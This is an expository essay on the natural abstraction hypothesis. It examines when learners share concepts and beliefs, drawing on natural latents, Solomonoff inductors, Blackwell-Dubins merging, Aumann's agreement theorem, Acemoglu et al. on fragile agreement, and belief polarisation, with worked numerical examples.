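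Alice and Bob agree about a particular case, even though they may have looked at different things, so they share more than a vocabulary. But the premise already included this agreement. In this setting, "the temperature is 20°C" means that the observations will fall within a certain set, and Alice and Bob started out agreeing on the probability of every such set.

The two agents can disagree about anything outside X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell mention that "there might also be additional observables over which the agents disagree". Suppose that X₁ and X₂ are thermometer readings at the two ends of the box. Alice and Bob could make identical predictions about both readings even if she believes the gas is hydrogen and he believes it's helium. Their concepts of temperature would match perfectly, but they would disagree about whether the gas could burn.

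Alice and Bob can also come to disagree about the thermometers. Suppose they start with the same predictions, and then Bob reads one thermometer while Alice is out of the room. Bob is now sure of the temperature and Alice isn't. The translation between their variables still works, because it held for every observation that was possible at the start, and Bob's reading has only ruled some of them out.

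Ann and Ben, who disagreed about whether a coin was fair or two-headed, made different predictions about its tosses. Suppose they plan to toss it in two batches of 100. Their latent variable, fair or two-headed, is an exact mediator and very nearly redundant. A tail in either batch would prove that the coin is fair, and a fair coin has only a 1 in 2^100 chance of producing a batch with no tails. The variable is therefore very nearly a natural latent for both of them, though they disagree about its value.

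This is a counterexample to premise 3 in the theorem's own terms. It also shows that two people can share a concept without agreeing on observables. Such agreement is only one of the conditions under which Wentworth and Lorell can guarantee a shared concept.

### What noise does to a natural latent

Exact natural latents are rare, because they require a quantity that you can compute with certainty from either observable and that explains everything the observables have in common.

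*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) gives an example of how easily this fails. X₁ is a fair coin toss and X₂ is a copy of the result. If the copy is always right, the result is an exact natural latent carrying 1 bit. Suppose instead that the outcome of a fresh toss replaces the copy 1% of the time. All four combinations of heads and tails become possible, so you can no longer compute any informative quantity with certainty from each variable alone, and the shared quantity drops from 1 bit to zero. But the mutual information, which measures how much you learn about one variable from seeing the other, falls only to 0.955 bits, and is still 0.714 bits with 10% noise.

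The post connects the two natural latent conditions to older work in information theory. In 1973, Gács and Körner asked how much information two people could both extract with certainty if each saw only one of the variables, which corresponds to the redundancy condition. In 1975, Wyner asked how much information the simplest mediator must contain. The first amount is at most the mutual information, which is at most the second amount. An exact natural latent exists only if all three are equal. If the copy is wrong 10% of the time, for example, they are 0, 0.531 and 0.873 bits.

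So in a noisy world, a shared concept usually has to fall short on mediation, redundancy, or both. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) calculates the shortfall for two measurements that follow a joint bell curve. If the measurements are closely but not perfectly correlated, and the shared variable has to explain the whole correlation, each measurement lacks almost half a bit of information about the variable that only the other could supply. Allowing some mediation error reduces this redundancy error, but the larger of the two can't go below about a fifth of a bit. Strangely, these minimum errors rise as the measurements become more alike, and vanish only when the measurements are identical.

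Half a bit makes little difference here. The post explains it using a die of unknown bias, where Alice sees one long run of rolls and Bob sees another. Seeing Bob's run would double Alice's sample and so halve the variance of her estimate, which gives her half a bit of information however many rolls she had already seen. With 10,000 tosses of a roughly fair coin, the typical error in her estimate of the bias is about 0.005, and seeing Bob's 10,000 as well would reduce it to about 0.0035. The extra tosses would refine the last digit of her estimate, but she and Bob already agree on the earlier digits. So in practice, two people who look at different parts of a noisy system can expect to agree closely, though not exactly, on the value of a natural latent.

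### When predictions only nearly agree

In Wentworth and Lorell's results, the translation nearly works if the mediation and redundancy conditions nearly hold. But in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth showed that two people can make nearly the same predictions about observables without having nearly the same natural latents, at least if "nearly the same predictions" means a small KL divergence.

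The KL divergence of a distribution Q from a distribution P is the average evidence an observation provides for P over Q if P is correct. An observation that is 2^50 times as likely under P as under Q provides 50 bits of evidence for P. A divergence of zero means that P and Q are the same.

The counterexample uses a communication channel. X₁ is a million random bits that go in at one end, and X₂ is the million bits that come out at the other. The channel is either perfect, so that the output equals the input, or completely broken, so that the output is random and has nothing to do with the input. (In the post, Comcast maintains the broken one.)

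Each of these possibilities has an exact natural latent. For the perfect channel, it is the million-bit message itself. For the broken channel, the input and output share no information, so the natural latent is empty.

One agent is almost sure that the channel is perfect and gives a probability of 2^-50, less than one in a thousand trillion, to its being broken. The other is almost sure that it is broken and gives 2^-50 to its being perfect. In symbols, if P₀ is the distribution for the perfect channel and Q₀ the one for the broken channel, their predictive distributions are

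P = (1 − 2^-50) P₀ + 2^-50 Q₀

Q = 2^-50 P₀ + (1 − 2^-50) Q₀.

The divergence between P and Q is only about 50 bits in either direction. If P is right, the output will almost certainly match the input. P assigns any particular matching pair a probability of about 2^-1,000,000, and Q assigns it about 2^-50 times as much, because under Q the channel is perfect only with about that probability. The ratio is 2^50, or 50 bits of evidence. The calculation assuming Q is similar.

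Yet the agents' natural latents differ by a million bits. The message is very nearly a natural latent for the first agent. It fails only if the channel is broken, because the output then contains no information about the million-bit message. The average error is therefore about 2^-50 × 1,000,000 bits, or roughly 2^-30 bits. By the same calculation, the empty latent is natural for the second agent to within about 2^-30 bits.

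Larger numbers make the mismatch worse. If the channel has N bits and the less likely possibility has probability 2^-M, the divergence is about M bits and the errors are about N/2^M. N can therefore be far larger than M while both latents stay arbitrarily close to natural. So a small divergence between two people's predictions puts no useful limit on how much their natural latents can differ.

How bad this is for the hypothesis depends on whether the two agents really have nearly the same beliefs. Fifty bits is tiny next to a million, but one agent is virtually certain that the output will match the input, and the other is virtually certain that it won't. Most people would call that a sharp disagreement. Wentworth concedes that a small KL divergence may be the wrong test of whether two distributions are close, though he would like to keep it because it fits well with the rest of information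 theory and with thermodynamics.

Some readers of the post questioned whether anything had gone wrong. One pointed out that a single experiment can decide between two theories of the brain and change which categories neuroscientists use, even if its result takes very little information to state. On this view, a good account of concepts should allow a small amount of evidence to change them a lot.

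The same reader suggested that a realistic agent wouldn't look for one latent variable to cover both possibilities. People with two incompatible theories of a system usually keep both in mind and ask which is right. If the agents do this, each has a concept of a working channel, a concept of a broken one, and a probability for each possibility. Like Ann and Ben, they then have the same concepts but very different probabilities, so what looked like an extreme difference in concepts is a difference in belief.

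One of Wentworth's own repairs leads to a similar result. A general recipe for constructing a natural latent has the agent take each observable in turn and draw a new value for it from its distribution conditional on the others. For the agent who trusts the channel, the new values will nearly always be copies of the message, with a small chance of noise, while for the other agent they will nearly always be noise, with a small chance of being copies. Because the agents expect different values, their latents still differ by about a million bits in how much information they typically contain. But the agents now agree, to within about 100 bits, on what any given value of the latent would imply about the input and output.

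A month later, Wentworth added a proof that latents built by this recipe match to within some bound when the agents' predictions are close. He calls the bound mediocre because it gets worse as the number of observables grows. He also suggests avoiding the problem by basing the theory on a single true distribution that both agents try to learn about. The agents' agreement would then come from their shared environment instead of being assumed in their beliefs, but they would still have to learn enough about that environment to benefit from it.

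### Learning that water is H2O

Discoveries pose a less artificial problem for agreement on observables. A person who learns that water is H2O changes many of her predictions. For example, she now expects an electric current passed through water to produce hydrogen and oxygen. Because her new predictions don't match her old ones, the theorem can't guarantee a translation between her concepts of water before and after the discovery. Yet she seems to have kept the same concept, as chemists seem to have kept their concept of an atom when they found that atoms have parts.

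The theorem can cover part of this case, since X₁ and X₂ don't have to include everything she might observe. She could leave out the experiments with electric currents and keep only the observations that the discovery didn't affect, such as how water looks and pours. If her concept of water is a natural latent over those observations, and her predictions about them stay the same, the concept will survive. But a discovery about what water is made of could easily shift some of those predictions slightly, and the channel example shows that she can't assume a slight shift is harmless.

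People probably don't need to agree exactly on observables to share a concept such as water, just as Ann and Ben didn't. But the theorem requires exact agreement, which seriously limits its intended uses. Wentworth and Lorell want it to help with translation between humans and AI systems, and between old scientific theories and new ones. An AI system that predicts the world better than people do must make some predictions that differ from theirs, and a better theory must likewise differ from the one it replaces. The theorem's guarantee covers only the parts of the world where the predictions match.

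### Two Solomonoff inductors in a bar

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024) presents another version of the theorem, which doesn't use predictive distributions. The learners are Solomonoff inductors, idealised reasoners that consider every computer program that could have produced their data and favour the shorter ones. In the paper's story, a customer and a bartender are both Solomonoff inductors. The customer is in a foreign country and doesn't know what the drinks are called, so he points at another customer's drink and asks for "one of those". The bartender points to a picture on the menu to check, then brings the drink the customer expected. The puzzle is how they picked out the same category after pointing at only a couple of examples, when the bartender might have sorted drinks by alcohol content and the customer by colour.

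Suppose both of them have seen the same collection of drinks, each described by a string of bits. They each try to compress the collection into one file shared by all the drinks and a small extra file for each drink, so that a computer can reconstruct any drink's string from the shared file and that drink's extra file.

In this setting, mediation means that the shared file and all the extra files together are about as long as the shortest possible description of the whole collection. Anything that two drinks have in common must then go into the shared file, because otherwise the description would include it twice. Redundancy means that, for each drink, the shared file and that drink's extra file together are about as long as the shortest possible description of that drink alone. The shared file then can't contain anything that even one drink lacks, because it would waste space in that drink's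 description.

If the customer and the bartender each find a shared file that meets both conditions, a short program can turn either file into the other. The program's length depends on how far the files fall short of the two conditions, and it also grows with the logarithm of the length of the data's shortest description. For data that compress to a million bits, that logarithm is about 20.

This version handles the million-bit channel well. Suppose both agents have seen the channel's input and output strings. If the strings match, the best compression stores the message once, in the shared file, whatever the agents had expected. If the strings are unrelated, the shared file is empty for both agents. A 50-bit difference in their starting assumptions adds at most about 50 bits of error, which is negligible next to a million.

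In the Solomonoff version, the agents agree because they have both seen the same strings. In the bar example, the post likewise assumes that both inductors observe all the drinks and divide the world into individual drinks in the same way, and calls this its "most egregious simplification". The inductors also need to use the same computer, or else accept the overhead of simulating one on the other, and they must share any background knowledge they rely on. So the Solomonoff version replaces shared predictions with shared data. That may be more realistic, but it isn't an argument from shared concepts alone.

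The post proves in full that the files are translatable if they exist, but not that they exist. It says that a natural latent isn't guaranteed in general, and a reply in the discussion below it says that most sets of strings have none. A reviewer complained that the post contains no rigorous example or proof of existence. The post suggests that real data may have much simpler structure once the inductors take their background knowledge into account, but this is a conjecture. Shortest descriptions are also uncomputable, so no actual learner could follow the procedure exactly.

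For a menu with several types of drink, the post also requires the inductors to sort the drinks into groups so that the drinks in each group share a natural latent and the groups share no information with one another. Only one such sorting is possible, because any two drinks that share information must go in the same group. The post doesn't work out what happens when the groups share a little information, as gin and vodka presumably do.

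If everything works, the customer and the bartender agree on how to sort the drinks they have seen and on roughly what another drink of the same type would be like. Each can use the shared file to predict the new drink, and their predictions will be about the same, which is why the customer isn't surprised by what arrives. This is a general belief about a kind of drink, so the Solomonoff version does produce some agreement in belief. That agreement comes from the data they share and from both of them compressing those data about as well as possible. They can still disagree about anything that depends on what only one of them knows. For example, the bartender may have heard that the bar is closing for good tomorrow, while the customer expects it to stay open.

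## When shared concepts and shared evidence produce shared beliefs

The customer and the bartender come to agree about drinks because they have seen the same drinks. Wentworth has suggested that shared data strongly influence learners in general. One objection to the hypothesis is that AI systems will form human-like abstractions only if they start with similar priors (the probabilities a learner assigns before seeing any data). Wentworth granted that this was technically true, but replied that the data should "completely swamp" the influence of an "extremely wide range" of priors.

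He was defending convergence on abstractions. If beliefs also converged, premise 3 would need only a small change, because the data would lead learners with the same variables to the same answers wherever they started.

### How data swamp a prior

The effect is strongest in the example of Ann and Ben's coin. Ann's odds that the coin is fair rather than two-headed are 9 to 1, and Ben's are 1 to 9. After each toss, they each use Bayes' rule to multiply their odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the coin is fair divided by its probability if the coin is two-headed. For heads, this ratio is 0.5/1, or one half, for both of them.

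After ten heads in a row, Ann and Ben have both divided their odds that the coin is fair by 1,024. Ann now puts the probability at about 0.9%, and Ben puts it at about 0.01%. They started 80 percentage points apart and are now less than one point apart.

Ann's odds are still 81 times Ben's, as they were at the start, but both are now so sure that the coin is two-headed that the difference hardly matters. Even someone who started at a billion to one in favour of the fair coin would need only about 30 more heads than someone who started at even odds to reach the same confidence, since 2^30 is about a billion.

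Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, find a strong version of this idea in the statistician Leonard Savage, who argued in 1954 that a Bayesian who gives the truth any probability above zero will eventually learn it, as long as the signals are informative. Two people who see the same signals should therefore eventually agree.

Ann and Ben had several advantages. They saw the same tosses, and neither had ruled out either kind of coin. If Ben had given the fair coin a probability of zero, that probability would have stayed at zero even after a tail, because zero times anything is zero. The two kinds of coin produce different results in the long run. Ann and Ben also agreed on how strongly a head counts against the fair coin, which is easy to take for granted.

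### Two forecasters and a surveyor

In an invented example, Dana and Eli want to know whether there is oil under a field. Let H be "yes" if there is oil and "no" if there isn't. Both give "yes" a probability of 0.5. A surveyor visits the field several times and reports "yes" or "no" after each visit. Dana thinks each report has an 80% chance of being right. Eli thinks each has a 20% chance, perhaps because he believes the surveyor's instrument is wired backwards. Both think the surveyor's errors on different visits are independent.

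The first three reports are all "yes". Dana's probability of oil is now

0.5 × 0.8³ / (0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³) = 0.256 / 0.260 = 0.985,

and Eli's is

0.5 × 0.2³ / (0.5 × 0.2³ + 0.5 × 0.8³) = 0.004 / 0.260 = 0.015.

The two denominators are equal, so Dana and Eli thought three "yes" reports equally likely. In fact, they assign the same probability to every possible sequence of reports. For a sequence with k "yes" reports out of n, it is

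0.5 × 0.8^k × 0.2^(n−k) + 0.5 × 0.2^k × 0.8^(n−k).

For Dana, the first term covers the case where there is oil and the second the case where there isn't. For Eli it is the other way round, but the sum is the same. They also agree that the next report has a 79% chance of being "yes".

So Dana and Eli have the same variable, the same prior for it, the same evidence and the same predictions about the surveyor, but they disagree almost completely about the oil. More reports widen the disagreement. After ten "yes" reports in a row, Dana's odds are about a million to one in favor of oil, and Eli's are about a million to one against.

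Nobody could tell from Dana's and Eli's predictions about the surveyor whether Eli disagrees with Dana or has only swapped the words. If he used "oil" to mean "no oil", his model would be identical to hers. The natural latent theorem wouldn't help either. Over long batches of reports, H is very nearly a natural latent for both of them, but the translation that the theorem guarantees would match Dana's "oil" with Eli's "no oil", because those are the states in which each expects the surveyor to say "yes".

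But suppose someone could drill, and that drilling always reveals whether there is oil. Dana's probability of three "yes" reports followed by the drill striking oil is 0.5 × 0.8³ = 0.256, and Eli's is 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.004. After the three reports, Dana would pay 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the drill strikes oil, and Eli would sell her one for 10 cents. Their dispute is real, because swapping the words wouldn't change what comes out of the ground. They agree about what will be observed only if the result of drilling is excluded.

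They would still disagree about what drilling would find even if nobody ever drilled. The dispute would be verbal only if "oil" just meant whatever makes the surveyor say "yes".

Dana and Eli are both completely certain about how reliable the surveyor is, but a little doubt wouldn't bring them to agree if they saw only the reports. Suppose each gives a 1% chance to the other's view of the surveyor. Both views assign the same probability to every sequence of reports, so no sequence can favour one view over the other. As "yes" reports accumulate, Dana's probability of oil approaches 99% and Eli's approaches 1%.

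Drilling quickly solves the problem, which a million more reports couldn't do. If the drill finds oil after three "yes" reports, that result is 64 times as likely on Dana's view of the surveyor as on Eli's, so Eli's probability that Dana is right about the surveyor rises from 1% to 39%. If the same thing happens at a second field, it rises to about 98%.

### Merging of opinions

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published the best-known theorem on how shared data produce shared predictions. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains it using two agents who watch the same endless stream of observations. The agents start with probability distributions P and Q, respectively, over all possible streams.

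The theorem requires absolute continuity, meaning that Q gives probability zero to every event that P gives probability zero. Let dₙ be the largest difference, after n observations, between the probabilities that the two agents assign to any future event. If the condition holds, Q gives probability 1 to dₙ shrinking to zero. If it also holds with P and Q swapped, both agents are certain that their predictions will merge. *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) describes this two-way condition as agreement on what events are possible.

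The proof tracks the ratio of the probability of the observations so far under Q to their probability under P. Whenever the agents make different predictions, the next observation tends to be more probable under one distribution than the other, which changes the ratio. Absolute continuity ensures that the ratio converges to a finite value, which is above zero with probability 1 under Q. Once the ratio has nearly settled, the agents can't still disagree much about future observations, because if they did, those observations would move the ratio again.

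QuantEcon simulates this with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. At the start, one agent assigns a probability of 0.11 to heads on the next toss, and the other assigns 0.89. After 600 tosses, 64.3% of them heads, the two agents' predictions differ by only about one percentage point.

The agents are still some way apart by the stricter measure, dₙ, which has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23. This measure covers every future event, including whether the long-run share of heads will be above a particular number close to 0.64. A small difference between the agents' estimates matters a lot for questions like that. From there, dₙ shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tosses, so reducing it to 0.01 would take roughly 340,000 tosses.

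If absolute continuity fails, the agents' beliefs may never converge, however much data they share. Suppose one agent is certain that a coin lands heads 60% of the time and another is certain that it lands heads 70% of the time. Both consider every finite run of tosses possible, so nothing they see will prove either of them wrong, and they will keep predicting 60% and 70% forever.

Agreement about the near future can require less than absolute continuity. Suppose the second agent instead spreads her probability over every possible bias. The first agent is certain that the long-run share of heads will be exactly 60%, and the second is certain that it won't be, so absolute continuity still fails in both directions. But if the first agent is right, her prediction for the next toss will approach his. *Compatible Measures and Merging* gives an exact condition for a weaker kind of merging, which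 covers only near-future events and allows for rare exceptions. It finds many cases that meet this condition without absolute continuity.

The range of priors this leaves depends on what the learners are trying to predict. A coin with a fixed bias has only one unknown number, so almost any spread-out prior will do. Two learners with priors over everything that might ever happen have far more ways to rule out different things. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, a paper on learning in economics, calls for "genuine, substantive restrictions on beliefs" and suggests basing them on experiments with people. Such restrictions would leave far fewer priors than Wentworth's "extremely wide range".

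Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees agreement only about future observations. If Dana and Eli see only the surveyor's reports, they satisfy its condition because their predictions were identical before the first report arrived.

### Same prior, different evidence

Blackwell and Dubins assume different priors and the same data, whereas Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, considered two people with the same prior and different data. He proved that if their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

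Alice and Bob from the gas example can illustrate the theorem with a simpler problem, which is Aumann's own example with numbers in place of his abstract states. Someone picks a number from 1 to 4 at random. Alice learns only whether it is greater than 2, and Bob learns only whether it is 4. Each knows what kind of information the other has. They want to know whether the number is either 1 or 4.

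Suppose the number is 1. Alice knows it is 1 or 2, so her probability is 1/2. Bob knows it is 1, 2 or 3, so his is 1/3. Each can also work out the other's probability. Alice knows the number isn't 4, so Bob must be at 1/3. Bob knows Alice has narrowed it down to one of the two pairs, and each pair contains exactly one of the numbers in question, so she must be at 1/2. They know they disagree, and neither has a reason to change.

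The theorem doesn't apply yet, because the probabilities aren't common knowledge. Bob thinks the number might be 3. If it were, Alice would know only that it was 3 or 4, so she couldn't tell whether Bob's probability was 1/3 or 1. Once Bob announces that his probability is 1/3, both know that the number isn't 4, and both know that they know it. Alice replies that hers is still 1/2. If the number had been 3, Bob's announcement would have reduced her probability to zero, so Bob can rule out 3 as well. He moves to 1/2, and they agree, though neither has told the other what they saw.

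The theorem has a short proof. If it is common knowledge that Alice's probability for the event is q and Bob's is r, then those are their probabilities in every situation they can't jointly rule out, so their averages over those situations are also q and r. Because Alice and Bob have the same prior, both averages equal the probability of the event given that one of those situations is the real one, so q equals r.

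This is a striking amount of agreement, but the common prior is a very strong assumption. It has to cover both the question and how the evidence relates to it. Dana and Eli both started at 0.5 for oil, but they didn't have a common prior in this sense, because they gave different probabilities to the surveyor saying "yes" when there was oil. When Eli hears that Dana is at 0.985, he learns nothing he couldn't have predicted from her faith in the surveyor. Aumann remarks that trying to reconcile probabilities makes sense if it is a way of exchanging information, but not if the differences in priors are innate.

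Aumann also considers whether his theorem counts against the economist John Harsanyi's idea that rational people's probabilities should differ only when their information does. People who respect each other's opinions often still disagree. He doesn't find this conclusive, because each may suspect the other of systematic errors, such as ignoring unpleasant facts.

In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman (2015) makes the philosophical objection that the proof of Aumann's agreement theorem uses several assumptions that the usual statement leaves out. For instance, it must be common knowledge which prior the two people share and that each updates it by Bayes' rule. This is a demanding requirement for two people, and even more so for two unrelated machine-learning systems.

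### When the signals are uncertain

Economists who assume common priors usually justify the assumption by arguing that people with long shared experience should have learned to agree by now, whatever they believed at first. Acemoglu and colleagues examined whether this argument holds when people aren't quite sure how to interpret what they observe.

In the standard model, the world is in state A or state B, and everyone sees the same stream of signals, each of which is either *a* or *b*. Everyone knows how often each signal appears in each state. For example, *a* might make up 75% of signals in state A and 25% in state B. With enough signals, anyone can tell which state the world is in.

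Now suppose Fay and Gus have slightly different views about the signals. Fay gives state A a prior probability of 1/3, and Gus gives it 2/3. Fay is 99.9% sure that the signals match the state between 74.5% and 75.5% of the time. Gus is 99.9% sure that they match it between 76.5% and 77.5% of the time. Each leaves a 0.1% chance that the signals are unrelated to the state, in which case all long-run shares of *a* are equally likely.

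Suppose the share of *a* settles at 75%. Fay concludes that the state is almost certainly A. Gus expected either about 77% or about 23%. Because 75% matches neither, he decides that the signals were uninformative and goes back to his prior of 2/3. They have seen the same infinite stream of signals but remain about 33 percentage points apart.

They could have predicted this, because at the beginning each is about 99.9% sure of learning the true state and about equally sure that the other won't.

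Data can't swamp the prior here, because the likelihood ratio stops growing. Each head that Ann and Ben saw halved their odds on the fair coin, and there was no limit to how far the odds could fall. For Fay and Gus, the odds of A against B in the long run are

prior odds × f_A(ρ) / f_B(ρ),

where ρ is the long-run share of *a*, and f_A and f_B are how likely the person thought that share would be in each state (strictly, probability densities). Once they know ρ, further signals add nothing. The ratio is about 100,000 for Fay, but for Gus it is 1, so his prior survives intact.

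The disagreement takes a long time to appear. If 75 of the first 100 signals are *a*, both Fay and Gus are more than 99.9% sure of state A, because 75 out of 100 is an ordinary result if the true rate is 77%. Gus needs tens of thousands of signals to be confident that the rate is too low for his theory. By 50,000 signals, his confidence in state A is back at about 2/3. Acemoglu and colleagues prove a similar general result. If the standard model leads to agreement and people's doubts about it are small enough, their beliefs will be close for a long time, even if they later drift apart.

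Acemoglu and colleagues use an example to show why Gus's change of mind can be reasonable, even though more *a* signals would seem to be more evidence for A. In the example, inspectors are looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at one site is strong evidence, and residue at three sites looks like proof. But if the inspectors find residue everywhere in the country, they will start to suspect their instruments. In the standard model, by contrast, someone who is certain that the share must be 75% or 25% never questions the model, even if 90% of a million signals are *a*. She becomes ever more certain of state A and attributes the extra *a* signals to chance.

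Their main theorem is that every version of the standard model is fragile in this way. However small the doubts, some way of arranging them leaves people with substantially different beliefs in the long run. But the theorem doesn't imply that most small doubts have this effect. Fay and Gus disagree so much because each was confident of a narrow range and the two ranges didn't overlap.

With smoother doubts, the result depends on how quickly people's probabilities fall off as the share of correct signals moves away from what they expect. People still come to agree if the probabilities fall off exponentially or faster, as in a normal bell curve. If they fall off more slowly, as a power of the distance, some disagreement remains, though it can be small. Take two people with equal priors who are almost sure of their estimates, and whose probabilities fall off with the square of the distance.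 By the paper's formula, they end up about 4 percentage points apart if one expects the signals to be right 70% of the time and the other 80%, and about 26 points apart if they expect 60% and 90%.

Shared evidence can produce close agreement even when people interpret it a little differently, but it may not. In all these cases, people still come to agree on how often each signal will appear in future. Acemoglu and colleagues stress that this is different from agreeing on the state, which is usually what people care about. Economists judging a policy, for example, want to know what it will do, not just what the next study will report.

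### Moving apart on the same evidence

Two reasonable people can change their beliefs in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence, as Dana and Eli did. Psychologists call this belief polarisation. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that it can follow from ordinary probability theory, even for people who agree on all the relevant variables and how they are related, though many psychologists have taken it as a sign of irrationality.

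In one example, two doctors see a patient who has either disease 1 or disease 2. A test shows high cholesterol, and each doctor becomes more confident in a different diagnosis. This can happen if what the test result indicates depends on the patient's blood sugar. Suppose both doctors believe that a patient has a 90% chance of high cholesterol with either disease 1 and low blood sugar or disease 2 and high blood sugar, and a 10% chance otherwise.

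The first doctor gives disease 1 a probability of 60% and low blood sugar a probability of 90%. For her, the probability of high cholesterol is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 if the patient has disease 1, and 0.18 if the patient has disease 2. When the test shows high cholesterol, her probability of disease 1 rises to 87%. The second doctor gives disease 1 a probability of 40% and low blood sugar a probability of only 10%. For him, the two probabilities of high cholesterol are reversed, so the same test result lowers his probability of disease 1 to 13%.

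Unlike Dana and Eli, who disagreed about how far to trust the surveyor, these doctors agree on what the variables are, which affect which, and by how much. They disagree only about the probable state of this patient. But the same test result widens the gap between their estimates from 20 percentage points to 74.

Repeating the cholesterol test wouldn't bring the doctors' estimates closer together, because it can't distinguish disease 1 with low blood sugar from disease 2 with high blood sugar. A blood sugar test would bring them closer. If the result were low, the first doctor would put the probability of disease 1 at 93% and the second would put it at 86%.

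Jern and colleagues also work out when polarisation of this kind is impossible. They consider two people who agree on how the variables are related but may assign different starting probabilities to those at the beginning of the causal chain. If those variables can affect the data only through the hypothesis, both people must change their minds in the same direction. If one of them can affect the data by another route, as blood sugar does, the two people can move in opposite directions, either towards each other or further apart.

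In the best-known experiment on polarisation, from 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two fictional studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other finding that it doesn't. Both groups became more convinced of what they already believed. Jern and colleagues suggest that the participants may have assumed that most experts disagreed with them and that researchers tend to find what they expect. Under those assumptions, the reaction can be rational, but this doesn't establish that the participants were reasoning well.

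Such cases needn't be rare. Jern, Chang and Kemp ran simulations for *Bayesian Belief Polarization* (2009) and found polarisation "relatively common" within the class of Bayesian models they considered.

This kind of explanation is limited because, as *Rational Polarization* points out, the standard Bayesian assumptions don't let people predict which way their own opinions will move. The first doctor thinks the cholesterol test has a 56% chance of coming back high, which would raise her probability of disease 1 to 87%, and a 44% chance of coming back low, which would reduce it to 25%. The weighted average is 60%, which is where she started. So if people can foresee that reading about politics will make them more extreme, a hidden variable like blood sugar can't make that rational on the standard assumptions. The paper rejects some of those assumptions to solve this problem.

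### What the inference needs, and what scale supplies

These results suggest how to repair premise 3. Learners with the same variables will reach nearly the same beliefs on a question if they also have the same evidence about it, compatible priors, and enough computing power to work out what follows, and if the evidence can identify the variables' values. To be compatible, priors must not rule out possibilities that the others allow, and they must agree closely enough on how the evidence bears on the question.

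The natural abstraction hypothesis provides none of these, but scale (training larger models on more data with more computation) might provide some.

Training on more text probably gives models more shared evidence, at least about public facts, because two models trained on most of the public internet have seen much of the same text. But data outweigh a model's prior on a question only when enough of them bear on that question. A corpus may mention the boiling point of water millions of times and the opening hours of a village library once. A trillion more words about other things will make little difference to what a model should believe about the library. Models may also have different evidence where it is private or recent, or where their developers add different material later in training.

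The case for compatible priors is weaker. A larger network can represent more possibilities, so it is less likely to rule out the truth because it can't express it. But Dana and Eli disagreed because they trusted the surveyor to different degrees, not because either failed to imagine a possibility, and making both of them cleverer wouldn't change that. Two large models could also differ in how much they rely on newspapers, official statistics or anonymous posts. Training could make them converge on this too, if there are enough cases where someone later checked the answer.

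Whether evidence can identify a variable depends more on the variety of the evidence than on the amount. A million more surveys would not help Dana and Eli answer their question, but two wells would nearly settle it. A larger dataset therefore helps if it adds new kinds of observation, such as measurements alongside written reports about them. It doesn't help if nobody recorded anything that could decide the question, such as what a long-dead person was privately thinking on a particular afternoon.

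Of the premises behind shared beliefs, scale most directly helps satisfy the one about computation. All the theorems above describe learners who apply Bayes' rule without error, however long the calculation. Real learners can have the same evidence and still disagree because one has worked out a consequence that the other missed. A model with more computing power should miss fewer consequences, though even a very large one can't work out everything that follows from what it has read.

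## How much each version of the hypothesis supports

Ann and Ben, like Dana and Eli, disagreed about variables they already shared. The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect real learners to share variables too, but people hold versions that differ greatly in strength. Stronger versions imply that two learners can form more of the same propositions, and so have more to agree or disagree about.

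### One set of concepts, or a choice

*The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a survey of the evidence for Wentworth's conjecture, uses John Maxwell's distinction between a "unique" and a "useful" version of the hypothesis. In the "unique" version, humans and AI systems will converge on one definitive set of abstractions. In the "useful" version, only a limited range of abstractions help with prediction, and humans use some of them. An AI system that looked widely enough would have a good chance of finding ours, but it might rely on others.

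If the unique version is true, fully developed learners can understand anything any other learner thinks. But they can still disagree as widely as Wentworth's two programs, which have exactly the same variables.

The unique version may also describe only the concepts learners end up with. A commenter on the survey suggests that learners approach the natural abstraction as they gain knowledge, and that improving an approximation often means breaking it, as physicists did when they moved from classical to quantum mechanics. Two learners could therefore have quite different concepts on the way to the same ones, and an AI system much more capable than people would be further along.

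The useful version allows for permanent differences. The survey gives the example of navigators, who have used different concepts in different cultures. Their tools, goals and beliefs may have determined which concepts they chose from those the sea and sky made available.

Two learners with moderately different concepts can differ greatly in what they are able to believe, because most beliefs involve several concepts at once. Suppose there are 100 useful concepts and each learner picks 60 at random. On average they will share 36, so each will have 60% of the other's concepts. But if a proposition uses three of the first learner's concepts, the chance that the second learner has all three is only about 21%. Real learners wouldn't choose at random, since some concepts are useful to almost everyone, and they can learn a missing concept when they need it. These factors narrow the difference,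 but it can still be large.

A learner who lacks a concept often just has no opinion on claims that use it. Someone with no concept of snow doesn't believe that snow is warm. But a missing concept can also cause disagreement about things that both learners have concepts for. In the earlier medical example, high cholesterol is a sign of disease 1 if the patient's blood sugar is low and of disease 2 if it is high. Suppose two doctors both understand what disease 1 is, but one has never heard of blood sugar. If half her past patients with each disease had low blood sugar, she will have found high cholesterol in half the cases of each disease, and will think the test is useless. When a new patient has high cholesterol, she stays at her initial 50% for disease 1. Her colleague also starts at 50%, but knows that this patient's blood sugar is low and goes up to 90%.

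### Sharks, dolphins and compression

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* defends a weaker view, which takes its name from convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have similar bodies, although their ancestors were very different. All needed to swim fast without wasting energy, and few shapes are good for that. But the shape also depends on having a backbone, which evolved only once. Squid and octopuses have no backbone and look nothing like sharks, even though they hunt in the same sea.

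On this view, learners converge on a concept if they have similar data, pressures and tasks, and if there are few good solutions. The convergence may be reliable in practice but still disappear when a learner's architecture or training changes.

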